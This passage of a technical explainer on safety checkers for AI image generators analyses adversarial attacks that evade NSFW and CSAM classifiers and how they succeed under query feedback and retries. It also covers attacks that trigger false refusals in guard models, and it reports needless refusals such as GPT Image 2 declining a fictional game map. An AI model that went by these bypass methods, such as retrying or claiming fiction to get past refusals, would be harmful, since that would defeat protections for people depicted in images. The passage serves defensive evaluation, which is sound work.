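With feedback, the bypass rate for image targets rose from 7.5% to 80% on the CLIP checker and from 0.5% to 18.5% on the vision transformer. *Mirage* attributes the increase to the checker's answers, which let the attacker adjust the upload after each attempt. But the attack with feedback was also allowed up to 50 queries per target, and retries help even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each query had an independent chance of success equal to the no-feedback rate, 50 queries would get past the CLIP checker for 98% of targets, past NudeNet for 53% and past the vision transformer for 22%. All three figures are higher than the rates *Mirage* achieved with feedback.

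Retries alone probably don't explain the successful attacks. Against the vision transformer, these took about nine queries on average. Blind retries with a 0.5% chance of success each would have averaged about 24, counting only successes within the first 50 queries. Either the answers to earlier queries helped or a few targets were much easier than the rest. A run with the same number of queries but no learning between them would have shown which explanation was right.

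Either way, an operator can limit how many attempts an account gets. An attacker with one attempt and an image target would have failed more than nine times in ten against any of the three checkers. The operator can also withhold scores, though not the verdict itself, because a user who gets no picture knows that something blocked it. Making the attacker use fainter changes would probably achieve less. When *Mirage* varied its perturbation budget from 4/255 to 12/255, the results showed no consistent trend.

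A strict checker also leaves the attacker few examples to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues put the open generator FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation service and counted the pictures that passed moderation but that their calibrated judge classified as violations. With a permissive threshold on the moderation score, 1,444 attempts produced 51 such pictures. With a strict threshold, 1,550 attempts produced 3, too few to train the kind of attack they were testing.

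### Why results on commercial services don't isolate the checker

Kharlapenko and colleagues also attacked commercial services. They made three pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if people confirmed explicit nudity in at least one. At best, they succeeded with 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. If the three pictures were independent, this would mean that about 4.7%, 3.3% and 1.1% of individual pictures were explicit.

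These rates aren't the miss rates of the companies' output checkers. A successful attack also has to get past the prompt filter and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content:

success rate = P(prompt passes) × P(picture is prohibited) × P(checker misses it)

Each factor after the first applies only to attempts that got through the earlier stages. A success rate of 4% could come from a checker that misses 4% of prohibited pictures, behind a prompt filter and a generator that stop nothing. It could also come from a checker that misses 80%, behind a filter and generator that together stop 95% of attempts. An outsider would measure the same success rate on both services, even though the first has a good output checker and the second a poor one.

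Jin and colleagues tested a system that used GPT-4o-mini to filter prompts and MultiHeaded, the set of linear probes described earlier, to check pictures. Two attacks got 50% to 58% of their prompts past both, but people confirmed harmful content in 8% or fewer. Most of the attempts that got through had produced harmless pictures. Tested alone on 5,439 unsafe generated pictures, MultiHeaded caught only 54%. Factors other than the output checker therefore explain much of the attacks' low success rate.

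Results for *SneakyPrompt* show how much the rest of the setup matters:

| Test | System attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SneakyPrompt* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own checker | 100% |
| *Mirage* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same checker | 39% |
| Jin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GPT-4o-mini and MultiHeaded | 7% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 0% |

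The results in the table depend on more than the output checker, so they can't be used to rank checkers. The first two rows involve the same checker and nearly the same generator, but different prompts and definitions of success. In the last two rows, a prompt filter may have stopped many attempts before there was an image to check.

Pictures that get through a commercial service are also an unusual sample. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran public detectors on pictures that people had confirmed showed explicit nudity. The percentages are the share of these pictures that each detector caught.

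| Source | Confirmed pictures | Stable Diffusion's checker | NudeNet | LAION's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 | 73% | 55% | 95% |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 | 5% | 24% | 57% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 | 14% | 5% | 77% |

Detection was much better on pictures from Leonardo.ai, the easiest of the four services to attack, where 40% of prompts succeeded. The stricter services had presumably stopped the obvious pictures, leaving those that are hard for automatic classifiers to detect. The figures for the last two services are based on about 20 pictures each, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, an operator shouldn't expect a public detector added behind a commercial service to catch most of what its existing checks miss. Researchers who use NudeNet to count successful attacks on these services will also miss most of them.

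### Testing one layer at a time

In one experiment with their FLUX.2 system, Kharlapenko and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed only the threshold for blocking finished pictures. Two attacks trained against the permissive threshold succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures at that threshold and on none at the strict one, so the stricter output check must account for the difference. The strict threshold didn't make the system safe, because the researchers' own attack still succeeded on nearly 5% of prompts, according to their automatic judge. A threshold this strict would probably also block many harmless pictures, which these success rates don't measure.

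The simplest way to compare different checkers is to generate the pictures once with every filter switched off, have people label them without knowing any checker's results, and run each checker on the same pictures. This measures P(c = 1 | h = 1) directly, and the pictures labelled as permitted give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Jin and colleagues tested checkers in roughly this way, on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe pictures. To measure resistance to attack, the collection would also need pictures from inputs designed to evade a checker.

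A fixed collection of images can't represent an attacker who adapts to the checker's output, since that attacker would produce different images for each checker. Testers therefore have to run the attack afresh against every checker, with the same generator, targets and number of attempts. They also need a control run with no checker, to measure how often the attack produces prohibited content, and one with retries that don't use the checker's output, to measure how much the feedback adds. *Mirage* includes only the first of these controls.

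Outsiders can't do any of this on a commercial service. Some services report the stage at which they refused a request, as Google does through its response codes, so a tester can count the pictures the output checker blocked. But the tester never receives those pictures, so they can't tell which were prohibited or calculate what share of prohibited pictures the checker missed. The operator can calculate that share by labelling samples of both the blocked and the passed pictures.

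## Detecting synthetic child sexual abuse imagery

Generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to test a checker, is a crime in the UK, the US and many other countries, because the law there generally covers AI-generated images as well as photographs. Detector developers therefore depend on the few organisations that may lawfully hold CSAM, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the national reporting hotline.

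### Matching known images

Most detection starts with hash matching. After an analyst confirms that an image is CSAM, software reduces it to a short string of numbers called a hash, which organisations can share without sharing the image. A platform computes the hash of each upload and checks it against the shared hashes. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that a perceptual hash can still identify a known image after someone has resized or compressed the file.

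Suppose each hash has 256 bits, and two unrelated pictures agree on any given bit about half the time. Their hashes will then differ in about 128 bits, and almost never in fewer than 80. The platform declares a match only when far fewer bits differ, so it rarely mistakes an innocent picture for a known one.

Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued. Unlike CLIP embeddings, perceptual hashes are close together only for copies of the same picture, so the hash of a new abuse image is about as far from every hash on the list as the hash of a holiday photograph is.

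Hash matching is of little use for checking a generator's output, because nearly every image is new. It is useful for checking uploads and for finding more copies of a generated image once an analyst has confirmed that it is CSAM. NCMEC offers a separate hash list for AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds such material and gets it removed, added 317,101 images and videos to its own hash list in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

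Detecting new images requires a classifier, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market. Most platforms that disclose their classifier name either Google's or the one from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit. Ordinary moderation services cannot replace these classifiers. For example, OpenAI's free omni-moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but the category applies only to text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the model.

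### Estimating age

A CSAM classifier has to judge both whether a picture is sexual and whether the person shown is a child. The law usually sets the threshold at 18, but appearance changes gradually, and people of the same age can look several years apart. Any age estimated from a picture therefore has a margin of error, which matters most near 18.

The table shows the share of people whom a system would treat as children with the cut-off at an estimated age of 18 or 23. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years (an invented figure).

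| Actual age | Treated as a child, cut-off 18 | Treated as a child, cut-off 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 16 | 79% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 21% | 88% |
| 30 | almost 0% | 0.3% |

The higher cut-off protects nearly all the 16-year-olds but treats most 20-year-olds as children. Shops accept a similar trade-off when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The shop can then check the customer's date of birth, which a person reviewing an image usually can't do.

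A person who doesn't exist has no true age, so an age estimate can only reflect how old the figure appears to be, and any age label in a dataset of synthetic people records somebody's impression. The law also relies on appearance. The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs however they were made, and treats one as showing a child if that is the predominant impression. Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from an actual minor in its definition. If someone has altered a photograph of a real person, that person does have a true age, which investigators may be able to establish.

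A service that blocks all sexual pictures avoids much of this difficulty, because it has to judge age only when deciding whether to report a picture. A service that allows adult content also has to judge age correctly when deciding whether to block one. Stable Diffusion's checker uses "special care" concepts and does not need a numerical age.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images that may be new CSAM, along with a model card. The classifier also estimates whether the material is AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Organisations can use it for free if OpenAI approves them, and approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a launch partner that makes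 free moderation software called Coop, calls the model card the first for any CSAM classifier in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. This solves the legal problem of obtaining examples, but past cases contain only material that somebody found and reported, so they may differ from the images the classifier is used on. The same images also circulate for years. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier may score well only because it has memorized the image. The model card has a section on OpenAI's deduplication of the data.

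OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images users uploaded. The card reports results for photographs and AI-generated material.

The card's most worrying figures are the offline results by demographic group. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images that labellers had tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black people, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. Performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

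Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set reflects reality, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the labels need work too. No other developer publishes such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether competing classifiers do better or worse. The article praises OpenAI for disclosing the gap. At least one of the article's five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST.

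The online test compared the new classifier with the tool OpenAI was already using. By OpenAI's estimate, the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. Reviewers would spend less time on false alarms, and fewer innocent users would come under suspicion. The comparison doesn't show how much abuse both tools missed.

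OpenAI also explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real traffic, where prohibited images are much rarer. Three companies that tried the classifier before its release reported their own results:

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, for the strongest flags only |
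| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action against an account |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one kind of material |

The three figures measure different things on different material, so they can't be ranked or averaged. A person still needs to review the flags, because reviewers confirmed only 72% of the strongest ones as new CSAM.

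In a complete system, hash matching identifies known images and the classifier scores the rest. Trained reviewers then examine what the classifier flags, decide what to do about the account, and report confirmed cases to NCMEC. The hash of a confirmed image can go on a shared list, so that other platforms can recognise copies without a classifier. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detectors, and ROOST has begun researching the detectors' accuracy.

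### Why developers couldn't test their models

Developers normally test whether a model can produce a prohibited kind of image by asking it for one and looking at the result. For CSAM, running that test may itself be an offence. *Evaluation without Generation*, a 2026 paper discussed below, notes that in the US and several other jurisdictions even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal, regardless of intent or whether the attempt succeeds.

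*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that independent developers, researchers and company representatives, as well as users, may face criminal consequences when a model generates CSAM. The liability of those behind the model can depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and the provider's content moderation policies, so a provider's choice of safeguards may affect its own legal position.

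British ministers came to see the ban on testing as a safety problem. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that a fix has worked. He was proposing amendments to what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. An earlier draft had let the government authorise testing for CSAM. The amendments extended this to other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The minister said in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that public safety organisations had faced the same legal risk as developers.

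The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create a defence for people the Secretary of State has authorised to test. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft. A company that began testing without authorisation would have no protection.

The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator optimised for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Without an exemption, a safety researcher who obtained such a model to study it could commit this offence. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that the testing defence can cover possession for an appropriate purpose, and that the communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. The government says the offence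 is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise ordinary AI developers.

The US has no federal equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that companies and researchers who test models for this capability have no federal protection. In July 2026, MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* still described generating CSAM for any purpose as illegal in the US.

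### Auditing a model without producing an image

The method MIT announced avoids the legal problem by never producing a picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Thorn, had first described it in April in *Evaluation without Generation*.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' method is designed to detect whether an adaptor was trained directly on CSAM. Adaptors are small add-on files that specialise an open image model for a particular subject or style. Sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face host large numbers of them, and their operators need to know which ones to refuse.

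To find out, they attach the adaptor to its base model and feed in random noise, with no prompt. As the model processes the noise, they record the numbers in some of its internal layers at each step, and they never decode the result into a picture. In the simplest version, they then average the records:

Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, Hₜ is the list of internal values at step t, and T is the number of steps. The average, Φ, summarises how the adapted model behaves. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors of known type, uses Φ to sort new ones into harmless, adult and CSAM-specialised. The researchers kept the noise random instead of optimising it for the task, partly because optimising it might legally count as intent to generate the material.

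The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 adaptors trained on ordinary pictures and 1,000 trained on adult pornography. A classifier like this can score well by recognising a particular dataset instead of its subject. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the method separated adult from ordinary adaptors well but did little better than chance at telling two ordinary datasets apart, or two adult ones, which suggests that it was responding to the subject. On a third model, SDXL, it seemed to respond to both the subject and the dataset.

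For the main test, authorised organisations kept the CSAM-specialised adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them. The method identified all of them, on all three base models:

| Base model | CSAM-specialised adaptors | Identified | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 100% | about 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 100% | about 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 100% | about 4% |

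The last column gives a 95% upper limit calculated from the sample sizes, assuming that these adaptors are typical of others. The 100% accuracy reported in MIT's announcement is the method's recall, which doesn't count false alarms. The method wrongly labelled under 1% of the harmless adaptors as CSAM-specialised on the first two models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. A site that screened 100,000 harmless adaptors a month would get fewer than 1,000 false alarms at the lower rate and about 4,200 at the higher one.

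The method also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors. Some of these flags may be correct, since the adaptors' makers could have included CSAM in the training data, and the researchers recommend further inspection. Inspection is difficult for a hosting site, which can't lawfully generate images to check. Suriyakumar and colleagues present their findings as evidence that the groups can be separated in their data, but say the results don't amount to near-perfect detection in practice.

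Their method also doesn't measure what an ordinary base model can produce, because it detects only deliberate specialisation. It can't show how well a hosted service's output checker works either, so testing one still requires labelled material from an authorised organisation. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes another image-free audit that combines four kinds of evidence, but leaves the experiments to future work.

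### How many reports there are

NCMEC's CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's updated *Generative AI* page lists more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 total. NCMEC had first given a total of 1.5 million, which MIT and others repeated, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that investigators could act on.

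Even the lower figure includes over 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies found in training data, which may be photographs of real abuse, and over 30,000 reports of attempts to generate CSAM, so it isn't a count of synthetic images. Just over 7,000 reports, or about 2%, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. For comparison, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds that year, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

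The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos among the material they assessed in 2025, up 14% on the year before. Videos rose much faster, to 3,443 according to the UK government's factsheet, an increase of 26,385% that implies there were only 13 in 2024. If the two sets of figures use the same definitions, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The IWF then found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

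Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But these reports may include images made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

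All these totals depend on how thoroughly people look for abuse imagery. ROOST notes that a small group of companies makes the great majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing. If better tools reach more of those providers, the numbers could rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### Is a real child at risk?

In the UK, a realistic abuse image is illegal whether or not the child exists, so a platform can remove it without checking whether the child is real. Investigators do need to know, because if they mistake a photograph of real abuse for a synthetic image, a child may go without help. If they make the opposite mistake, they may spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist.

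Synthetic abuse imagery includes both wholly invented people and altered photographs of real children, so reviewers need to know more than whether AI was involved. A signal such as the one in OpenAI's classifier can help them decide what to look at first. But an image that scores high for AI generation may still show an identifiable child who is being blackmailed, or a past victim whose abuse images an offender has reused.

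IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated on grounds such as obvious mistakes in it or a statement from the victim, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Such mistakes become rarer as generators improve, making AI images harder to recognize, so the IWF's count of them is probably an underestimate.

Reviewers therefore need to know where an image came from. The operator of a hosted generator is better placed to tell them than a social network, because it knows which images its service made and whether the user supplied a photograph. If the user did, the child in it may be real even though the output is synthetic. OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a user, keep records of each incident and include details such as IP addresses and device IDs in reports to NCMEC. These details can help the police find the person responsible and any child that person has access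 to. An output checker that blocks the image without keeping a record would leave investigators with nothing to follow up.

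## Permitted images that are blocked, and attacks that cause it

A stricter threshold in any output checker blocks more permitted images, as with the age cut-off in a CSAM classifier. The number of permitted images an operator is willing to block therefore limits how many prohibited ones its checker can catch.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a checker's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.14 for permitted pictures and another centred on 0.22 for prohibited ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table shows what happens as the operator lowers the threshold. The last column assumes that one picture in 1,000 is prohibited. All these numbers are invented.

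| Threshold | Prohibited pictures caught | Permitted pictures blocked | Extra permitted pictures blocked for each extra prohibited one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 84.1% | 0.13% | – |
| 0.19 | 93.3% | 0.62% | about 53 |
| 0.18 | 97.7% | 2.3% | about 375 |
| 0.17 | 99.4% | 6.7% | about 2,700 |
| 0.16 | 99.9% | 15.9% | about 19,000 |

Each step costs more than the one before. In a million pictures, the last step catches about five more prohibited ones and blocks about 92,000 more permitted ones. A step is worth taking only if

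cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > extra permitted pictures blocked for each extra prohibited one caught

An operator might accept 375 needless blocks to stop one fake nude of a real person, but not to stop one mildly gory picture, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category. The same trade-off applies to other ways of catching more prohibited images, such as checking a picture in tiles or blocking it if any of several checkers flags it, because these also produce more false alarms.

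OpenAI found the same trade-off in GPT-4o's image generator when it tested conversations based on human testers' attacks instead of synthetic ones. Letting the chat model refuse requests cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised needless refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Choosing between two checkers can involve the same trade-off. In UnsafeBench's hate category, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images. Going by the reported error rates, it caught about 26 more of the 160 hateful images than Q16 did, but wrongly flagged about 215 more of the 830 safe ones. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Qu and colleagues found the images by searching for hateful terms, so many of the safe ones probably resemble hateful ones.

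### Swimsuits, dolphins and doughnuts

Many false alarms have nothing to do with the prohibited subject, although the bell curves suggest that they are borderline pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though the pictures weren't explicit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

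Fifteen attempts are too few for a precise rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 75%), but the difference from the other names is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw". It may have learned the association from web pages that used the two together. They also found that some abstract images were close to the checker's forbidden concepts.

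Boykis's blocked dolphins are another false alarm with no obvious cause. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) looked for causes of false alarms by covering random parts of wrongly flagged pictures and measuring how the score changed. With Stable Diffusion's checker, the parts that affected the score included sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The two other classifiers tested flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

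They also ran all three on 11,685 pictures without people. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 131, or 1.1%, while a detector from LAION flagged one. LAION's detector probably learned from its training pictures that food is harmless, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker had no examples of what to allow.

### Pictures of women

LAION's detector did much worse on pictures of people. Leu and colleagues tested the three classifiers on about 11,000 captioned web photographs and 11,600 photographs of everyday scenes, which other researchers had labelled by the apparent gender of the people in them. The table shows the share each classifier flagged.

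| Classifier | Web photographs, women | Web photographs, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| A convolutional network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. LAION's detector responded mainly to their faces. In one picture it focused on a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less.

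Leu and colleagues treated every picture in both collections as harmless, so they counted each flag as a false alarm. If the web photographs included more suggestive pictures of women than of men, that difference would explain part of the gap in flag rates. This is less of a concern for the everyday scenes, where LAION's detector still flagged pictures of women about six times as often as pictures of men. If a generator's output resembled the web photographs, a service using this detector would deliver 993 of every 1,000 pictures of men but only 815 of every 1,000 pictures of women.

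All three classifiers flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often than pictures of people with darker skin. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the rates on web photographs were 5.2% and 1.6%. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the collection had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. It still had more than 1,000 pictures of darker-skinned people, so small numbers alone can't explain the gap, but the two groups may have appeared in different kinds of picture. A low false-alarm rate isn't necessarily good for a group, because a classifier that gives pictures of that group lower scores overall will also miss more of the prohibited ones. The audit didn't measure how many prohibited pictures the classifiers missed.

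According to the paper's table, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the web photographs of children and 4.0% of those of adults aged 30 to 64, although the paper's text describes a somewhat different pattern. The higher rate for children may be partly deliberate, since the checker lowers its thresholds when a child seems to be in the picture.

Commercial services have shown a similar pattern with women. In Pulitzer Center's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), a Guardian investigation, two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One of them, Gianluca Mauro, tested Microsoft's tool on himself. It rated him below 22% for "raciness" when he was bare-chested, 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra was held beside him. The same man was in each picture, so the bra must explain most of the change.

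Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men. The journalists published examples but no overall rates, so their article isn't enough to tell whether Microsoft is right. A high score doesn't necessarily block a picture, because the company that buys the tool decides how to use the score. Amazon said its tool only labels what it detects so that human moderators can assess it.

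### Medicine, art and fiction

The journalists also tested a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that shows how to examine a breast for lumps. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Microsoft's gave an 82% confidence score that it was sexually explicit, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Google's and Microsoft's tools also rated a picture of a pregnant belly as suggestive. If a health service used one of these tools to check generated illustrations, the tool might block the pictures the service most needed.

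Nudity detectors also flag art. Riccio and colleagues tested three detectors on 143 contemporary works that social networks had removed, and each flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. Among older, better-known nudes, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of those showing women and 5.5% of those showing men. Bumble's Private Detector had a similar gap between women and men, and OpenNSFW2 had almost none.

Riccio and colleagues tried to reduce these false alarms by giving CLIP permitted concepts as well as forbidden ones. They compared each picture with five phrases such as "fine art nudity" and five for pornography, then classified it by the group it matched more closely. This method flagged 15.3% of the removed works and missed 17.2% of a set of pornographic images. Private Detector did worse on both measures, flagging 21.5% of the works and missing 27.8% of the pornography. NudeNet flagged 34.7% of the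 works but missed only 4.2% of the pornography. The new method might suit a gallery's website, while a school would probably prefer NudeNet.

Fictional content can also cause needless refusals. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Trying again or explaining that the content was fictional got past such refusals with some models. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a prompt filter, the model or an output checker caused the refusal of the map.

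Even when a service reports which stage blocked an image, the user can't tell whether the block was a mistake. In *API Issue*, a developer asked OpenAI's image generator for six pictures and got none, because the service had blocked the output as sexual. The developer said ChatGPT always allowed the same kind of request, and wondered whether the model was making bad pictures or the checks were stricter for developers. Only OpenAI could look at the blocked pictures and find out. This is one reason most published false-alarm rates come from open classifiers or from services that accept any picture a tester uploads.

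### Catching more without blocking more

Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited pictures but also blocks more permitted ones. A checker that separates the two kinds more clearly can catch more prohibited pictures without blocking more permitted ones. In the invented example, raising the average prohibited score from 0.22 to 0.24 would increase the share caught at a threshold of 0.20 from 84.1% to 97.7%, with no extra false alarms.

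*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. The test had 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Five dedicated safety models wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.5% of the harmless pictures, but a low rate of false alarms did not mean that a model worked well. LlavaGuard raised no false alarms but caught only 1.6% of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

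GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when it worked from a general safety policy, and 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues split the policy into separate conditions for it to check. It raised no false alarms in 200 cases either way, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Harmless requests that closely resemble prohibited ones are harder to classify correctly. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) proposes a guard that stops unsafe requests during the early steps of generation. After extra training on 200 harmless prompts of this kind, the guard still stopped 5.27% of another 1,600 such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. That was the lowest rate of the seven methods compared, but the paper describes false alarms as a remaining weakness, especially on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

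### False alarms caused on purpose

An attacker can also alter a harmless picture so that a classifier flags it. The calculation is much the same as for evading a checker, except that the small pixel changes push the score towards "unsafe". *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical competitor who posts altered pictures of pets or landscapes online. People download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking a service to remove the background. The service's guard model, a classifier that checks the user's text and picture before they reach the main AI model, then rejects the request.

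The researchers took 100 harmless photographs from each of two public collections and had a language model write ten realistic requests for each. The attack counted as successful if the guard rejected a request it would otherwise have allowed. Against Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, it succeeded 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the collection and the perturbation budget. Across all four guards tested, the success rate ranged from about 70% to 86%.

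The attacker didn't need to know what the user would ask, because the changes made the picture itself look unsafe to the guard. The attacker could also choose which type of violation the guard reported. Llama Guard gave the intended label to about 80% of the altered pictures, whether that label was violent crime or sex-related crime. A service that suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend people for posting harmless pictures, such as a photograph of a van.

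These results assume a white-box attacker, meaning one who has the guard's weights. That is realistic for guards that anyone can download. But pictures altered to fool one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time, so an operator that keeps its guard's weights private is much less vulnerable to this attack. Ordinary processing of uploads helped only a little. Compressing the pictures cut the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them cut it to 61.4%.

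Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, based on example pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 and 16/255, about three and six times the limit in UnsafeBench, so some people might notice the larger changes.

The study tested guards on pictures that users supplied. It didn't test output checkers, which receive a hosted generator's pictures before a saboteur could alter them. Services that edit uploaded photographs are the more obvious targets. An altered upload might affect the edited picture enough to trigger the output check as well, but the changes would have to survive the generator, which the study didn't test.

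Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may disable safety mechanisms, though they didn't measure how often this happens. Someone running an open model can easily do so, and has good reason to if the checker replaces a harmless picture of a dolphin with a black square. Users of a hosted service can't disable the checker, but they can complain or leave, and the operator may respond by loosening the check or switching it off. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.18 back to 0.20 would cut the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.13% but increase the share of prohibited pictures missed from 2.3% to 15.9%.

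## Retraining and combining checkers

An operator can retrain a checker or combine it with other checks, rather than only moving its threshold. A defence can look strong in a test only because nobody tried to defeat it, so it matters whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

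minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier. The developer solves it approximately for each training picture, usually with a few PGD steps, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. With ten PGD steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, but the finished checker runs as fast as before.

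The other drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. A faint texture may be a good clue in these pictures, but an attacker can erase it within the budget, so the classifier learns to ignore it. Croce and colleagues found that their robust CLIP encoders lost accuracy on general image classification.

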